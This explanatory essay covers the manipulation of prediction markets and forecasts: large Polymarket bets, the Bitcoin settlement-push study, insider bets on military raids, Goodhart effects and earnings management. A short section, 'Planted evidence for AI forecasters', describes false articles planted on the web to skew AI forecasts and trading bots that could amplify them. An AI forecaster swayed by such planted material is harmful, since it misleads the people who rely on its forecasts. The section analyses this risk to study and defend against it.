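In 2024, a French national bet heavily on Donald Trump on Polymarket. Smart and colleagues put his bets at $45 million, more than the earlier press estimate, and say the bets temporarily raised Trump's odds. They cite the case as a reason to worry about manipulation, but the size of the bets doesn't show what he intended. Someone might buy contracts at 60 cents because he believes Trump has a 75% chance of winning, or only because he wants other people to believe it.

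Trump won, so the contracts paid out, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because the campaign in the earlier example also wins its bet half the time. The gap between Trump's prices on Polymarket and Kalshi also helps little, because a sincere buyer with that much money could have raised the price just as far.

How somebody trades can reveal more about his motives. A buyer who thinks a contract is underpriced has a reason to buy patiently, because each rise in the price reduces his profit. The TradeSports investor in 2004 kept selling as the price collapsed, which is hard to explain as an attempt to get a good return. The Polymarket trader's use of several accounts is more ambiguous. He may have wanted to hide the size of his bets so that others wouldn't raise their prices, or to make one buyer look like many. Records of private polling he had paid for would suggest that he believed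 his bets would win, while messages urging journalists to report the odds would suggest manipulation. He could also have had both motives, since a supporter who expects his candidate to win may be glad if his bets help.

### Odds in the news

Media coverage raises the reward for distorting a price, because far more people see the price than trade on it. Rhode and Strumpf point out that the October 2004 attack on Bush's price required only $20,000. A full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal, one of the papers that covered the attack, would have cost $200,000. They conclude that the investor succeeded if he wanted press attention. But the press also reported TradeSports' confirmation that one investor had caused the fall, so readers learned that somebody had attacked the market, which a campaign probably wouldn't pay to publicize.

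A news channel that displays live odds gives a manipulator a better opportunity, because viewers see the price without being told who moved it. The effect could be greatest near 50%. Smart and colleagues note that fast-moving headlines may reduce a probability to who is likely to win, so a tiny change can reverse the headline. In the automated market described earlier, moving a price from 49% to 51% would cost 80 cents on average. Even if *b* were $1 million, it would cost only about $800, though the buyer would have to put up much more at first.

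The Atlantic Council essay argues that foreign governments could manipulate prediction market prices for propaganda. In its main example, a hostile state places a single six-figure bet to move the price in a thinly traded market on whether a regime will fall by a certain date. The state's online accounts and friendly media then cite the price as neutral evidence that the regime is in trouble. The state could also spread fake AI-generated video to support the story. The essay recommends that news organisations explain whose beliefs the odds reflect, and that exchanges look for unusual trading that coincides with propaganda. It mentions that CNBC now discloses its investment in Kalshi when reporting on the exchange.

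The essay describes what could happen and doesn't document a government doing it. The first step is believable, since few traders know enough about a closed regime to bet confidently against a large buyer, and Hanson and Oprea's informed traders may never turn up. The last step is less certain, because a state can already spread rumours without buying anything. The bet is worthwhile only if people find a market price more convincing than a rumour and act on it, and there is little direct evidence that even donors and party leaders do so.

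### Planted evidence for AI forecasters

People can mislead an AI forecaster without placing a bet. Many of these systems search the open web before they answer, and almost anyone can publish there. False reports that appear on several sites might look like independent evidence and shift the forecast.

Markets at least pay people to correct such errors, but a reader who spots one in an AI forecast usually gains nothing by reporting it. Several AI forecasters may also agree because they have all read the same planted article. The error could even spread to a market through automated programs, which Rasooly and Rozzi report already do a large share of the trading on Manifold. If these programs relied on the same article, their bets would move the price towards the AI forecast and seem to confirm it.

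None of the experiments above measured how far planted material moves an AI forecaster. The closest evidence is indirect. A system that copied the prices in Rasooly and Rozzi's main experiment would still have been off by nearly three points, on average, 60 days after a five-point push. Researchers could test planted text by giving a system the same question with and without a false article and comparing the two probabilities. The difference would probably depend on how much other material was available. A forecast of a presidential election can draw on hundreds of polls, but a forecast of a town council vote might rely on three web pages.

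## Changing an event, or using secret knowledge of it, to win a bet

A campaign that overpays for contracts on its own candidate may accept a loss on the bet, but other people want to win their bets and can do so without any skill at forecasting. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a city opens a new bridge by Friday. The mayor could buy contracts and then open the bridge before it is ready, which changes the event. A clerk could buy contracts and put Friday's date on a certificate signed the following Monday, which changes only the record used to settle the contract. An engineer who has seen the unpublished schedule could bet on what she knows.

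For the mayor and the clerk, interfering pays if

*N*(*q*′ − *q*) > *C* + *rF*

where *N* is the number of contracts they hold, *q* and *q*′ are the chances of being paid without and with the interference, *C* is what the interference costs, *r* is the risk of getting caught and *F* is the penalty in dollars. If the clerk holds 50,000 contracts and a false date raises his chance of being paid from 20% to 90%, he gains $35,000 on average. Writing the date costs him nothing. With a 5% risk of getting caught, only a penalty worse than losing $700,000 would deter him. What protects many markets is their size, because he can't buy 50,000 contracts cheaply unless other people want to sell them.

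### Pushing the price of Bitcoin

Anyone with enough money can slightly move the price of an asset they have bet on. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied a Polymarket contract on whether Bitcoin would end a five-minute round at or above its starting price. Polymarket launched the contract on 12 February 2026, with a new round every five minutes, and took the prices from Chainlink, which combines data from many exchanges. A trader who holds "up" contracts can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds of a round, and if that lifts the price to the starting price or higher, each contract pays her $1.

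In a typical round, people traded about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest exchange. A bettor could influence the result despite that much Bitcoin trading, because she has to outweigh other traders only at the very end, and in half of all rounds the price moved by less than 0.07%. If she buys $2 million of Bitcoin and sells it a minute later for 0.03% less, she loses $600 plus fees. But if she holds 20,000 contracts and her purchase raises her chance of winning from 50% to 65%, her expected winnings rise by $3,000.

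Dai and colleagues built a model of such a trader. A dealer quotes prices for Bitcoin. Some of his customers know where the price is heading and others trade at random. One order arrives during the round and another just before settlement. A manipulator who holds "up" contracts does nothing if the first order was a purchase, because the price has already moved in her favor. If it was a sale, she buys just before settlement. The dealer knows that a late purchase may be hers and so contain no information about Bitcoin, so he raises his price less than he otherwise would. The more often she takes part, the less each purchase moves the price, so she does best by staying out of most rounds.

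The manipulator hurts even people who never trade with her. In the paper's numerical example, an ordinary bettor pays 50 cents for an "up" contract that has only a 47% chance of paying out. Without her, an ordinary late purchase after an early sale would bring Bitcoin back to its starting price, but the dealer, suspecting manipulation, lets it end slightly lower. The model's formulas imply that she makes only about 4% of contract purchases in this example. Her presence also makes Bitcoin's price less informative, even though Bitcoin becomes cheaper to trade.

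### What happened at settlement

After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of a round was about 50% larger, relative to the rest of the round, than it had been before. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in close rounds, where a push could decide the result, as in the others. These were the 6% of rounds in which the contract stood between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end. Bitcoin's price then reversed about a quarter of its last move within ten seconds in close rounds, and about a tenth in the rest. There was no such reversal before the launch. Real news about Bitcoin would have moved the price for longer.

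To find the rounds most likely to contain a push, Dai and colleagues compared the imbalance in the last ten seconds with the typical imbalance earlier in the same round. They took the top tenth, 1,613 of 16,073 rounds, in which the final imbalance was at least 16 times the typical one. Orders against the favourite often changed the winner:

| Favourite's price ten seconds before the end | Underdog's wins in normal rounds | Underdog's wins when a large late order backed it |
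|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70 cents | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80 cents | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90 cents | 9% | 54% |
| 90 cents or more | 1% | 34% |

These figures show that large late orders can change who wins, but not why anyone placed them. A dealer who has sold many "up" contracts might buy Bitcoin to protect himself. Dai and colleagues reply that he would buy gradually as his exposure grew, not all at once at the end. He would also have little to protect against when the favourite was priced above 90 cents, since small moves in Bitcoin then barely affect the contract's value.

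In Polymarket's public trading records, 821 of 243,155 accounts had traded in at least five of the suspect rounds and made at least $2,000 in them. Together they made $8.2 million in those rounds and about $90,000 in all the others. Market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million in the suspect rounds. Everyone else lost $7.6 million, or $4,715 a round, compared with $221 in a normal round. But the researchers chose the 821 accounts because they had made money in the suspect rounds, so some of them may just have been lucky. This also exaggerates everyone else's losses, because it removes winners from that group.

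A change in the rules provides better evidence of motive. In August 2026, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported on the first version of the study, Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, and it soon set the averaging period to the last 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the result by only a sixth as much. The late increase in trading was still about 3.3 times as large in close rounds as in others during the 79 days before the change, but that difference was no longer detectable in the 79 days after the 60-second average took effect. People who were trading on news or protecting themselves would have had much less reason to stop. The 921 accounts that met the profit test before the change made $7.4 million in suspect rounds before it and $8,000 afterwards. Accounts picked for past profits would probably have earned less anyway, but that alone is unlikely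 to explain so large a drop.

Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract shows little sign of manipulation. It had the same settlement rule and attracted plenty of money, but the late imbalance rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price and no reversal. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the contract's length. Over fifteen minutes, ordinary trading usually moves Bitcoin further from its starting price, so a push of a given size is less likely to decide the result.

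This is probably only part of the explanation. If Bitcoin moves at random, it ends about 1.7 times as far from its starting price after fifteen minutes as after five, so the same push would still decide the bet more than half as often. The actual fall, from 50% to 7%, is much larger. The fifteen-minute figures also come from the months before the five-minute launch, when fewer traders may have thought of the tactic.

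### Spoken words and a reporter's account

Some bets are on events that one person can easily change. In October 2025, people could bet on which words would come up when Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, discussed its results with analysts. At the end of the call, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the bets. He then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3", and everyone who had bet on those words won. There is no sign that he had placed a bet himself.

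Contracts on what politicians will say in speeches are common, but little money is traded on each. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counted 8,013 of them, with an average of about $37,000 traded on each. A speechwriter can win such a bet by adding a word to the speech. Campaign staff and speechwriters also already know many of the answers, a point from CNN quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Raise Insider Trading Fears* (2026).

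Bettors who can't change an event may try to change how it is reported. More than $14 million depended on a Polymarket contract about when Iran would strike Israel, and its rules excluded missiles that Israel intercepted. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian of the Times of Israel reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Jerusalem. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026), which quotes Fabian's account, describes how bettors pressed him to change the story. Somebody forged a screenshot in which he appeared to agree. Another bettor offered a different journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian. A man calling himself Haim mentioned Fabian's family and neighbourhood, said that he and others stood to lose $900,000, and threatened to spend at least that much to "finish" him.

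Fabian didn't give in, but the threats may still have been a reasonable gamble for anyone who cared only about money. If Haim's figure was true, even a 2% chance of success was worth $18,000, and the messages cost almost nothing to send. Only the risk of arrest could have made the threats unprofitable, and that risk depends on whether the police can identify the senders.

### Soldiers who bet on secret operations

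Betting on secret knowledge is easier still, because the bettor doesn't have to change the event. Gannon Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army's special forces, faces the best-known charges of this kind. Prosecutors say he helped plan and carry out the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. *Trial date set for US soldier in $400K Maduro prediction market case* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse him of using inside information to place 13 bets on Polymarket. He allegedly staked about $34,000 and won more than $400,000.

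CBS News' *U.S. soldier pleads not guilty to charges of gambling on Maduro raid* (2026) lists five charges, including theft of government information, commodities fraud and wire fraud. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of these markets, has also brought a civil case. Polymarket's chief executive says the company spotted the bets and told the government.

Van Dyke's lawyers have asked the court to dismiss charges. According to Fisher (2026), in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*, they argue that commodities law covers only contracts directly linked to an economic outcome, that his bet was just gambling, and that the alleged wire fraud had no victim. The judge seemed doubtful at a hearing on 7 October. She raised Venezuela's oil wealth and said that the core of the alleged crime was an official's use of confidential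 information, with the contract "just part of it". ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026) reported on 1 December that the trial was due to begin on 7 December, and that the defence was also disputing whether New York was the right venue.

In February 2026, a court in Tel Aviv unsealed an indictment against an air force reservist and a civilian friend. Ynetnews' *An Air Force major knew about the date of the attack* describes the allegations. The reservist, a major, learned at a classified briefing when Israel would attack Iran in June 2025 and told his friend by WhatsApp. The friend told five other people, won $162,663 on Polymarket and split the money with the major. In September he made about $5,000 more from a tip about a strike on Yemen.

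Prosecutors charged the major with passing on classified information, taking a bribe and obstructing justice. The friend's charges also include aggravated espionage. The major's lawyer called the indictment flawed and said prosecutors had dropped a charge of harming national security, according to Protos' *Israeli soldier allegedly used military secrets to gamble on Polymarket*. No verdict appears to have been reported. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen* reports the arrest of another air force officer over similar bets.

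### Looking for insiders in trading records

Court cases cover only the people who get caught, so the Anti-Corruption Data Collective looked for others by examining all 435,672 markets that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It defined a longshot bet as one in which an account spent at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices are accurate, such bets should win at most 35% of the time, and usually much less often. They won 14% of the time overall, 25% in political markets and 52% in markets on military and defence matters.

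The group then looked for accounts that won at least 90% of their longshot bets. These made up 11% of accounts in markets on elections and other matters that the public decides, and 18% in markets where an institution such as an army or a central bank decides. In military markets, winning longshot bets outnumbered losing ones in five of the six two-hour periods before the market closed.

Its case study is the American strike on Iranian nuclear sites on 21 June 2025. Eight accounts won longshot bets on the date and made $1.8 million between them. Four of the eight had almost perfect records on those markets and sold almost none of their contracts before settlement, whereas most winners took some profit early.

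Some of these people may well have been insiders, but the 52% figure is weaker evidence of that than it looks, because the bets aren't independent. The Saturday, Sunday and Monday markets on the Iranian strike all paid out because of one attack, so a single surprise can produce many winning longshots. A few surprising wars could raise the win rate even if nobody had secret information.

The timing evidence has a similar problem. A market on whether an attack will happen by a certain date can close early only if the attack happens, so anyone who bet on "Yes" shortly before an early close was bound to win. The group also counted back from when Polymarket settled the market, which may be some time after the attack, so some of the late winners may have read the news and bet before the price adjusted.

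The Anti-Corruption Data Collective acknowledges that luck and mispricing can also produce winning longshots, and that an account with one lucky bet has a perfect record. It adds that some automated traders look for and copy bets that seem to come from insiders. One leak could therefore produce dozens of suspicious accounts whose owners know no secrets. The analysis is good at identifying markets that deserve investigation, but it can't show how many insiders used them.

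### What an accurate price is worth

Defenders of insider betting say it makes prices more accurate, much as Henry Manne argued about shares in his 1966 book *Insider Trading and the Stock Market*. If an engineer knows her company's product will be late and bets on a delay, customers can learn something from the price that the company has hidden. Some companies have invited employees to bet on whether projects would finish on time.

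As with other early trading, outsiders benefit only if they have time to use the information. The argument also depends on their having a fair claim to it, and both conditions are doubtful for military secrets. Plans can change, so a careful insider waits until shortly before the attack, as the bettors on the Iranian strike seem to have done. He also wants to buy before the price rises, which gives him a reason to hide what he knows. The public then gets a few hours' warning at best, and the forces about to be attacked can make the most use of it. Ordinary traders who expect to lose to insiders may also stop betting, which leaves less money to reward research on the question.

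A bet can also give an official a reason to change what he does. Contracts on exact dates make this more tempting, because they are the hardest for everyone else to predict and so pay the most to somebody who can choose the day of an attack. In a sample of 56 Polymarket markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that "Yes" contracts naming a single day cost 10 cents on average, so a winning $1,000 bet made a profit of $9,000. Contracts covering more than a week cost 43 cents, so the same bet made $1,325.

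None of the cases above shows an official changing an event to win a bet. The charges against Van Dyke concern his use of information, and one of his lawyers says that only the president could have ordered the raid. But people well below a president can affect the date of a raid, for instance by reporting or not reporting a fault in a helicopter.

Suppose a minister plans a raid for 3 February, and a contract that pays $1 if the raid happens by 31 January trades at 10 cents. He buys 100,000 contracts at an average of 40 cents, which pushes the price to 80 cents. To win the bet, he brings the raid forward to 31 January, three days before the soldiers are ready, and makes $60,000. The market's last forecast was 80% and the event happened, so its squared error is 0.04. If he had never bet, the forecast would have stayed at 10%, the deadline would have passed without a raid, and the squared error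 would have been 0.01, so the market looks accurate either way.

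## When meeting or moving a forecast becomes the goal

Officials and executives often have a reason to interfere with a forecast even when they can't bet on it, because other people judge them by it. Suppose a city publishes a yearly forecast of deaths in house fires, based partly on how many homes have a smoke alarm on record. A forecast of 20 deaths frightens some residents into fitting alarms, and only 15 people die. The mayor then promises the fire chief a bonus if the next forecast is below 15. She uses the forecast because counting the actual deaths would take a year, and the total depends heavily on luck. The chief posts alarms to 40,000 households and records them all as fitted. The forecast falls to 11, but most of the alarms stay in their boxes and 14 people die.

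The forecast of 20 deaths was self-defeating, whereas the bonus had a Goodhart effect because it broke the link between recorded alarms and deaths that had made the forecast useful. Kehrenberg and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Drivers who jam a quiet road because a navigation system recommended it aren't trying to influence the recommendation, but families may buy books because a model treats books at home as a sign that a child will do well.

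### From money supply to Goodhart's law

The effect is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom. Economists had found a fairly steady relationship in earlier data between interest rates, incomes and how much money people held. This suggested that the authorities could control the money supply by changing interest rates, but the relationship broke down in the early 1970s. Goodhart wrote that any regularity of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities. Her version drops "tend", which matters because some measures keep part of their value after they become targets.

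The American economist Robert Lucas published a related argument in 1976, which economists call the Lucas critique. People decide what to do partly according to how they expect the government to act, so a relationship found under one policy may not hold under another. Suppose firms hire more people when prices rise unexpectedly, because each firm mistakes the general rise for extra demand for its own product. In past data, unemployment will then be lower when inflation is higher. But if a government keeps inflation high to create jobs, firms will come to expect it and the extra hiring will stop. These firms aren't trying to manipulate a statistic, as the fire chief is, but Lucas's point also applies to the mayor's forecast, because the statisticians built it from records made when nobody gained anything by recording an alarm.

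### A central bank that steers by private forecasts

A central bank with a 2% inflation target might use private forecasts to guide its policy, since the forecasters may know things it doesn't. *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) examines what happens if the bank adjusts its policy until those forecasts equal the target.

Suppose that if the central bank leaves interest rates alone, inflation will be 5% after a rise in energy costs and 2% without one. Forecasters can tell whether energy costs have risen, but the bank can't. To keep inflation at 2%, the bank has to lower it by three points in the first case and do nothing in the second. If forecasters expect the bank to succeed, they will forecast 2% in both cases, so the bank won't be able to tell from the forecast which response is needed. But if it responds the same way in both cases, inflation will differ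 between them, and well-informed forecasters won't forecast 2% in both.

No combination of forecasts and interest rates satisfies everybody's assumptions. Bernanke and Woodford describe strict targeting of forecasts as typically inconsistent with a *rational expectations equilibrium*, in which people make the best forecasts they can with the information they have, and those forecasts allow for the policy that follows from them. The difficulty is that a successful policy would remove the information it depends on, whereas the motorway with the slip road had no correct forecast because the authority's response changed abruptly at 50%.

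The bank could settle for bringing forecasts close to 2%. Suppose it lowers inflation by a fixed multiple of the gap between the forecast and the target, like the policymakers in Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model, and forecasters know the multiple:

| Multiple | Forecast if inflation is heading for 3% | Forecast if inflation is heading for 5% | Error in inflation if the bank misreads the forecast by 0.1 points |
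|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.1 points |
| 9 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.9 points |
| 99 | 2.01% | 2.03% | 9.9 points |

A larger multiple brings inflation closer to the target as long as the bank reads the forecasts perfectly. But it also moves the forecasts closer together, so the bank has to react more strongly to smaller differences. With a multiple of 99, a forecaster who rounds to one decimal place will report 2.0% in both cases. Bernanke and Woodford used a fuller model, with prices that adjust slowly and shocks to both supply and demand, and also concluded that policies close to strict targeting are likely to work badly.

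Bernanke and Woodford also found that, under a policy based on forecasts, an economy may have several equilibria and nothing to determine which one it reaches, a problem economists call *indeterminacy*. Suppose borrowers normally pay 4% interest and expect 2% inflation, so the real cost of borrowing is about 2% a year. For no good reason, forecasters begin to predict 5% inflation, and the central bank responds by raising the interest rate to 6%. The real cost of borrowing has now fallen to about 1%, so people borrow and spend more, and prices rise faster. The 5% forecast may then come true, although a 2% forecast would have come true as well. The central bank could prevent this particular case by raising the interest rate by more than the forecast rose, but Bernanke and Woodford found that forecast-based policies in general are especially prone to indeterminacy.

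They conclude that private forecasts may still be useful, but that a central bank needs its own explicit model of what causes inflation and how interest rates affect it. With such a model, the bank can work backwards from a forecast to the shock behind it. If its multiple is 9 and forecasters predict 2.3%, it can multiply the 0.3-point gap from its 2% target by ten and infer that inflation was heading three points above target. This works only if forecasts can differ from the target. A private forecast that always equals 2% may show that forecasters trust the bank, but it doesn't show that the current interest rate is right.

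Several central banks use their own forecasts to guide policy instead. Woodford, in *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, cites Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand, where the central bank publishes projections based on how it intends to set interest rates. The inflation projection may return to 2% after every shock, but the interest rates needed to get there will differ, and the bank can explain why. Svensson and Woodford (2003), in *Implementing Optimal Policy through Inflation-Forecast Targeting*, found that a suitably designed rule of this type can produce the best outcome for society in their model. However, the published version warns that a bank which looks only at the future is more likely to face indeterminacy. The best policy also takes account of past conditions, even ones that no longer limit what the bank can do, because people's earlier behaviour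 depended on whether they expected the bank to do this.

### Company earnings and analysts' forecasts

Stock-market analysts forecast each company's quarterly earnings, and the press compares the result with their average forecast, known as the consensus. Suppose a company with 100 million shares is about to earn 50 cents a share, and the consensus is 52 cents. To meet it, the company needs another $2 million in earnings. It could delay maintenance, offer discounts to bring forward next quarter's sales, or assume that fewer customers will fail to pay their bills. If it can raise earnings by as much as two cents a share in these ways, and wants to meet the consensus, any consensus from 50 to 52 cents will turn out exactly right, so the analysts will look accurate whether their consensus is 51 cents or 52.

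Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds*, examined the quarterly results of 5,387 firms between 1974 and 1996. They found that unusually few results fell just below the forecast and unusually many matched or slightly exceeded it, which is the pattern we would expect if executives push results up to the forecast. Their test for a sudden jump at the forecast gave a value of 5.63, where anything above 2 is strong evidence of a jump, and no nearby point reached 2. The median firm matched the consensus forecast exactly, but the average firm fell 5.43 cents short because some firms missed it by a long way.

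Degeorge and colleagues use a simple model to explain why executives might boost reported earnings to avoid a small miss but accept a large one. Their threshold is last year's earnings, but the same reasoning applies to a forecast. An executive receives one unit of pay for each unit of reported earnings, plus a bonus of 10 for reaching the threshold. Adding *M* units to this year's earnings takes *e*<sup>*M*</sup> − 1 units from next year's. An executive who is two units short can gain 12 now at a cost of 6.4 next year, which is worthwhile if we ignore next year's bonus. One who is three units short would gain 13 but lose 19.1. That executive will miss the threshold anyway, so may prefer to report even lower earnings this year and save the difference for next year.

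Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed executives and received responses from 401 firms. About 74% agreed that the consensus forecast was an important benchmark, compared with 85% for earnings in the same quarter of the previous year. About 86% said meeting benchmarks built credibility with investors and 77% said it helped management's reputation, but only 40% said it helped employees earn bonuses.

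Many executives also admitted that they would harm their companies to meet these expectations. According to Graham and colleagues, most would not start a worthwhile project if it meant missing the quarter's consensus forecast. About 80% would cut spending in areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to reach an earnings target, and 55% would delay a new project even at a small loss of value. The most quoted figure, 78%, is the share who would sacrifice value to make earnings smoother from one period to the next, which is a slightly different aim.

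Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part in the survey, and they described what they would do, not what they had done. They had little reason to invent such unflattering answers, so the practice is probably real. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, a follow-up by the same researchers, claims that companies trying to hit earnings targets destroy more value than recent high-profile frauds did, but it is hard to estimate that loss reliably from a survey of attitudes.

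### What the bunching proves

Some earnings results would bunch at the forecast even if executives never manipulated them, because good analysts are often right. Degeorge and colleagues therefore tested whether the number of results jumped at the forecast by more than the numbers at nearby points would predict. Their finding suggests that accurate forecasting is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it doesn't show whether companies moved their earnings towards the forecast or persuaded analysts to lower it.

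The company that expects to earn 50 cents can hint to analysts that business is poor. If they lower their forecasts from 52 to 49 cents, it can beat the consensus without cutting maintenance. Degeorge and colleagues repeat a story from *Fortune* about a meeting at which Bill Gates and Microsoft's finance chief gave analysts a bleak account of the company's future, then congratulated each other on lowering expectations. This is one anecdote, but executives interviewed for the 2005 survey also said that management can guide analysts' forecasts, whereas last year's earnings are very hard to change once filed. The bunching may therefore come from both altered earnings and altered forecasts.

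Durtschi and Easton argued in 2005 that bunching in earnings distributions doesn't by itself prove that anyone managed earnings, and that researchers' choices of data and calculations can create it. Degeorge and colleagues had already identified one such problem. Researchers often divide earnings per share by the share price to compare firms of different sizes. Companies report earnings per share in whole cents, so many results are exactly zero. After division, these all stay at zero while results of one cent spread out over many values, which can create a false peak. Degeorge and colleagues avoided this by leaving the figures in cents and excluding the firms with the highest and lowest share prices.

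Degeorge and colleagues also checked whether firms that had just reached a target did worse afterwards, as would be expected if they had borrowed from future earnings. Consistent with this, firms that matched or narrowly beat the previous year's earnings had a median increase of 8 cents the next year, compared with 13 cents for firms that had narrowly missed. But firms that had beaten the target by 5 to 9 cents, which would be expected to have less need to borrow, had a median increase of only 9 cents. Degeorge and colleagues didn't run this test for analysts' forecasts, because analysts adjust their next forecast to a firm's performance.

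More recent evidence suggests that the behaviour can change. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson reported in 2015 that a similar jump, between small losses and small profits, had disappeared after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American rules on financial reporting. A purely statistical artefact would probably not have disappeared then. But their result concerns profits, so it doesn't show that companies stopped aiming for analysts' forecasts. In Degeorge and colleagues' data, the forecast was the weakest of three targets, because it mattered only to firms that had also made a profit and matched the previous year's earnings.

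Investors can still learn something from a heavily managed number. If they believe that most companies can find an extra cent when they need one, meeting the forecast reveals little, but missing it by a cent suggests that the company has run out of ways to find one. One finance chief told Graham and colleagues that "if you see one cockroach, you immediately assume that there are hundreds". Companies therefore try harder to avoid a miss, which makes each remaining miss look worse.

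### Who can afford a better score

People scored by a published formula face the same incentives. *Strategic Classification*, a 2016 paper by Hardt and three colleagues, analyses a situation in which an institution announces how it will score people, and each person decides whether a better score is worth the effort or expense of changing the information it uses.

Suppose a school publishes a formula that forecasts each applicant's chance of graduating as 40%, plus one percentage point for every ten books at home. It admits anyone with a forecast of at least 60%, and every family would pay up to $900 for a place. Two children each have 150 books at home, so each has a forecast of 55% and needs 50 more books. One family can buy them for $10 each, so it spends $500 and the child gets in. The other family lives far from a bookshop and would have to borrow the money, so the books would cost it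 $25 each, or $1,250 in total, and it doesn't apply. The two children are still equally likely to graduate, because the added books go unread.

Raising the cut-off can make this worse. A family that pays $10 a book will buy at most 90 books, which adds nine points to its child's forecast. If the school raises its cut-off to 69%, that child can get in only with an original forecast of at least 60%, as the school intended. But a family that pays $25 a book will buy at most 36, which adds 3.6 points, so its child needs an original forecast of at least 65.4%. A child from that family with an original forecast of 62% would have got in under the old cut-off but can't under the new one.

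Changing an input to raise a forecast isn't gaming if the change also improves the outcome. If the first child reads the new books and learns from them, her chance of graduating may rise along with her forecast. A bank customer who starts paying bills on time to improve a credit score may become a safer borrower, or may be paying them with money borrowed elsewhere. A school can encourage improvement by using inputs that help to cause graduation, such as time spent studying, but first it has to find out which ones do. Books at home may predict graduation very well only because richer families own more of them and also pay for tutors. A correlation like that is good enough for forecasting until people have a reason to change the input.

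The fire chief faces a similar choice between improving conditions and improving the forecast. Suppose the formula lowers the forecast by one death for every 10,000 extra alarms on record. That rate was accurate when the service recorded only alarms it had fitted. The chief has $200,000 to spend. Fitting an alarm costs $20 and posting one costs $5, but only one in five households fits a posted alarm.

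| Choice | Alarms recorded | Alarms fitted | Fall in forecast deaths | Fall in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the alarms | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Post the alarms | 40,000 | 8,000 | 4 | 0.8 |

Posting the alarms is cheaper than fitting them and lowers the forecast four times as much, but it saves slightly fewer people. If one household in three fitted its alarm, posting would protect about 13,300 homes and save more people than fitting. The forecast falls by four either way, so the mayor can't tell from it whether posting saves more people or fewer. The forecast would also fall by four if the chief recorded 40,000 alarms that he had never bought.

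The city's statisticians may eventually notice that deaths haven't fallen as expected and correct the formula. If they find that each recorded alarm prevents only a fifth as many deaths as before, they will cut its weight to a fifth. But in a neighbouring city that uses the same formula and fits every alarm it records, 10,000 alarms will then lower the forecast by only 0.2 deaths instead of one. If that city's fire chief also has a bonus that depends on the forecast, he now has a stronger reason to start posting alarms instead of fitting them.

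## Who gains from public forecasts: farmers, fishing firms and traders

Most people read a forecast to decide whether to take precautions. Since at least the 1950s, meteorologists have used a *cost-loss model* to work out what a forecast is worth to these readers. Suppose frost strikes on 30% of nights, covering a field costs $20 a night, and frost does $100 of damage to an uncovered field. Without a forecast, a grower should cover her field every night, because $20 is less than the $30 she would lose on average by leaving it uncovered.

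Suppose a free and reliable forecast gives a 10% chance of frost on half the nights and 50% on the others. On the 10% nights, the farmer leaves the field uncovered and loses $10 on average. On the 50% nights, she pays $20 to cover it. Her average cost falls from $20 to $15 a night, so the forecast is worth $5 a night.

Her neighbour has no covers, so he loses $30 a night on average with or without the forecast. A company with 1,000 fields like hers saves $5,000 a night. All three get the same forecast for free at the same time, but they benefit very unequally.

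The benefit also depends on what protection costs:

| Cost of covering the field | Average cost without the forecast | Average cost with it | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| $20 | $20 | $15 | $5 |
| $30 | $30 | $20 | $10 |
| $40 | $30 | $25 | $5 |
| $60 | $30 | $30 | $0 |

The forecast can't change what a grower does if covering her field costs $5, because she always covers it, or $60, because she never does. It is worth most at $30, where covering the field and leaving it uncovered would otherwise cost the same on average. If the neighbour could rent covers for $20 a night, his average cost would fall from $30 to $15, and $10 of that saving would come from the cheaper covers alone. Cheaper protection may therefore help poor forecast users more than a better forecast would.

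### El Niño forecasts in Peru

Peru has one of the world's largest fisheries, and most of its catch is anchovy that factories turn into animal feed. During an El Niño, warm water spreads along the coast and anchovies become scarce or move out of reach. Forecasters gave some warning of the severe El Niño of 1997–98. In *Who benefits from climate forecasts?*, Pfaff, Broad and Glantz (1999) used that episode to question the assumption that such warnings help everyone.

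The prospect of a poor season gave fishing companies a reason to lay off workers early and banks a reason to lend less. Suppose a factory would have kept a worker on at $300 a month through two months of poor catches, in the hope that the fish would return. If the owner instead dismisses him immediately because a long El Niño is forecast, the owner saves $600 that the worker would have earned. The worker has more time to look for another job, but thousands of other people in the same port are looking too.

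In the cost-loss model, a forecast can't make its reader worse off, because she can always ignore it. A fishing worker can ignore an El Niño forecast too, but he can still lose his job if his employer acts on it. A company may also have more ways to respond than a worker does, such as postponing the purchase of a boat, moving its fleet to another port or fishing for another species.

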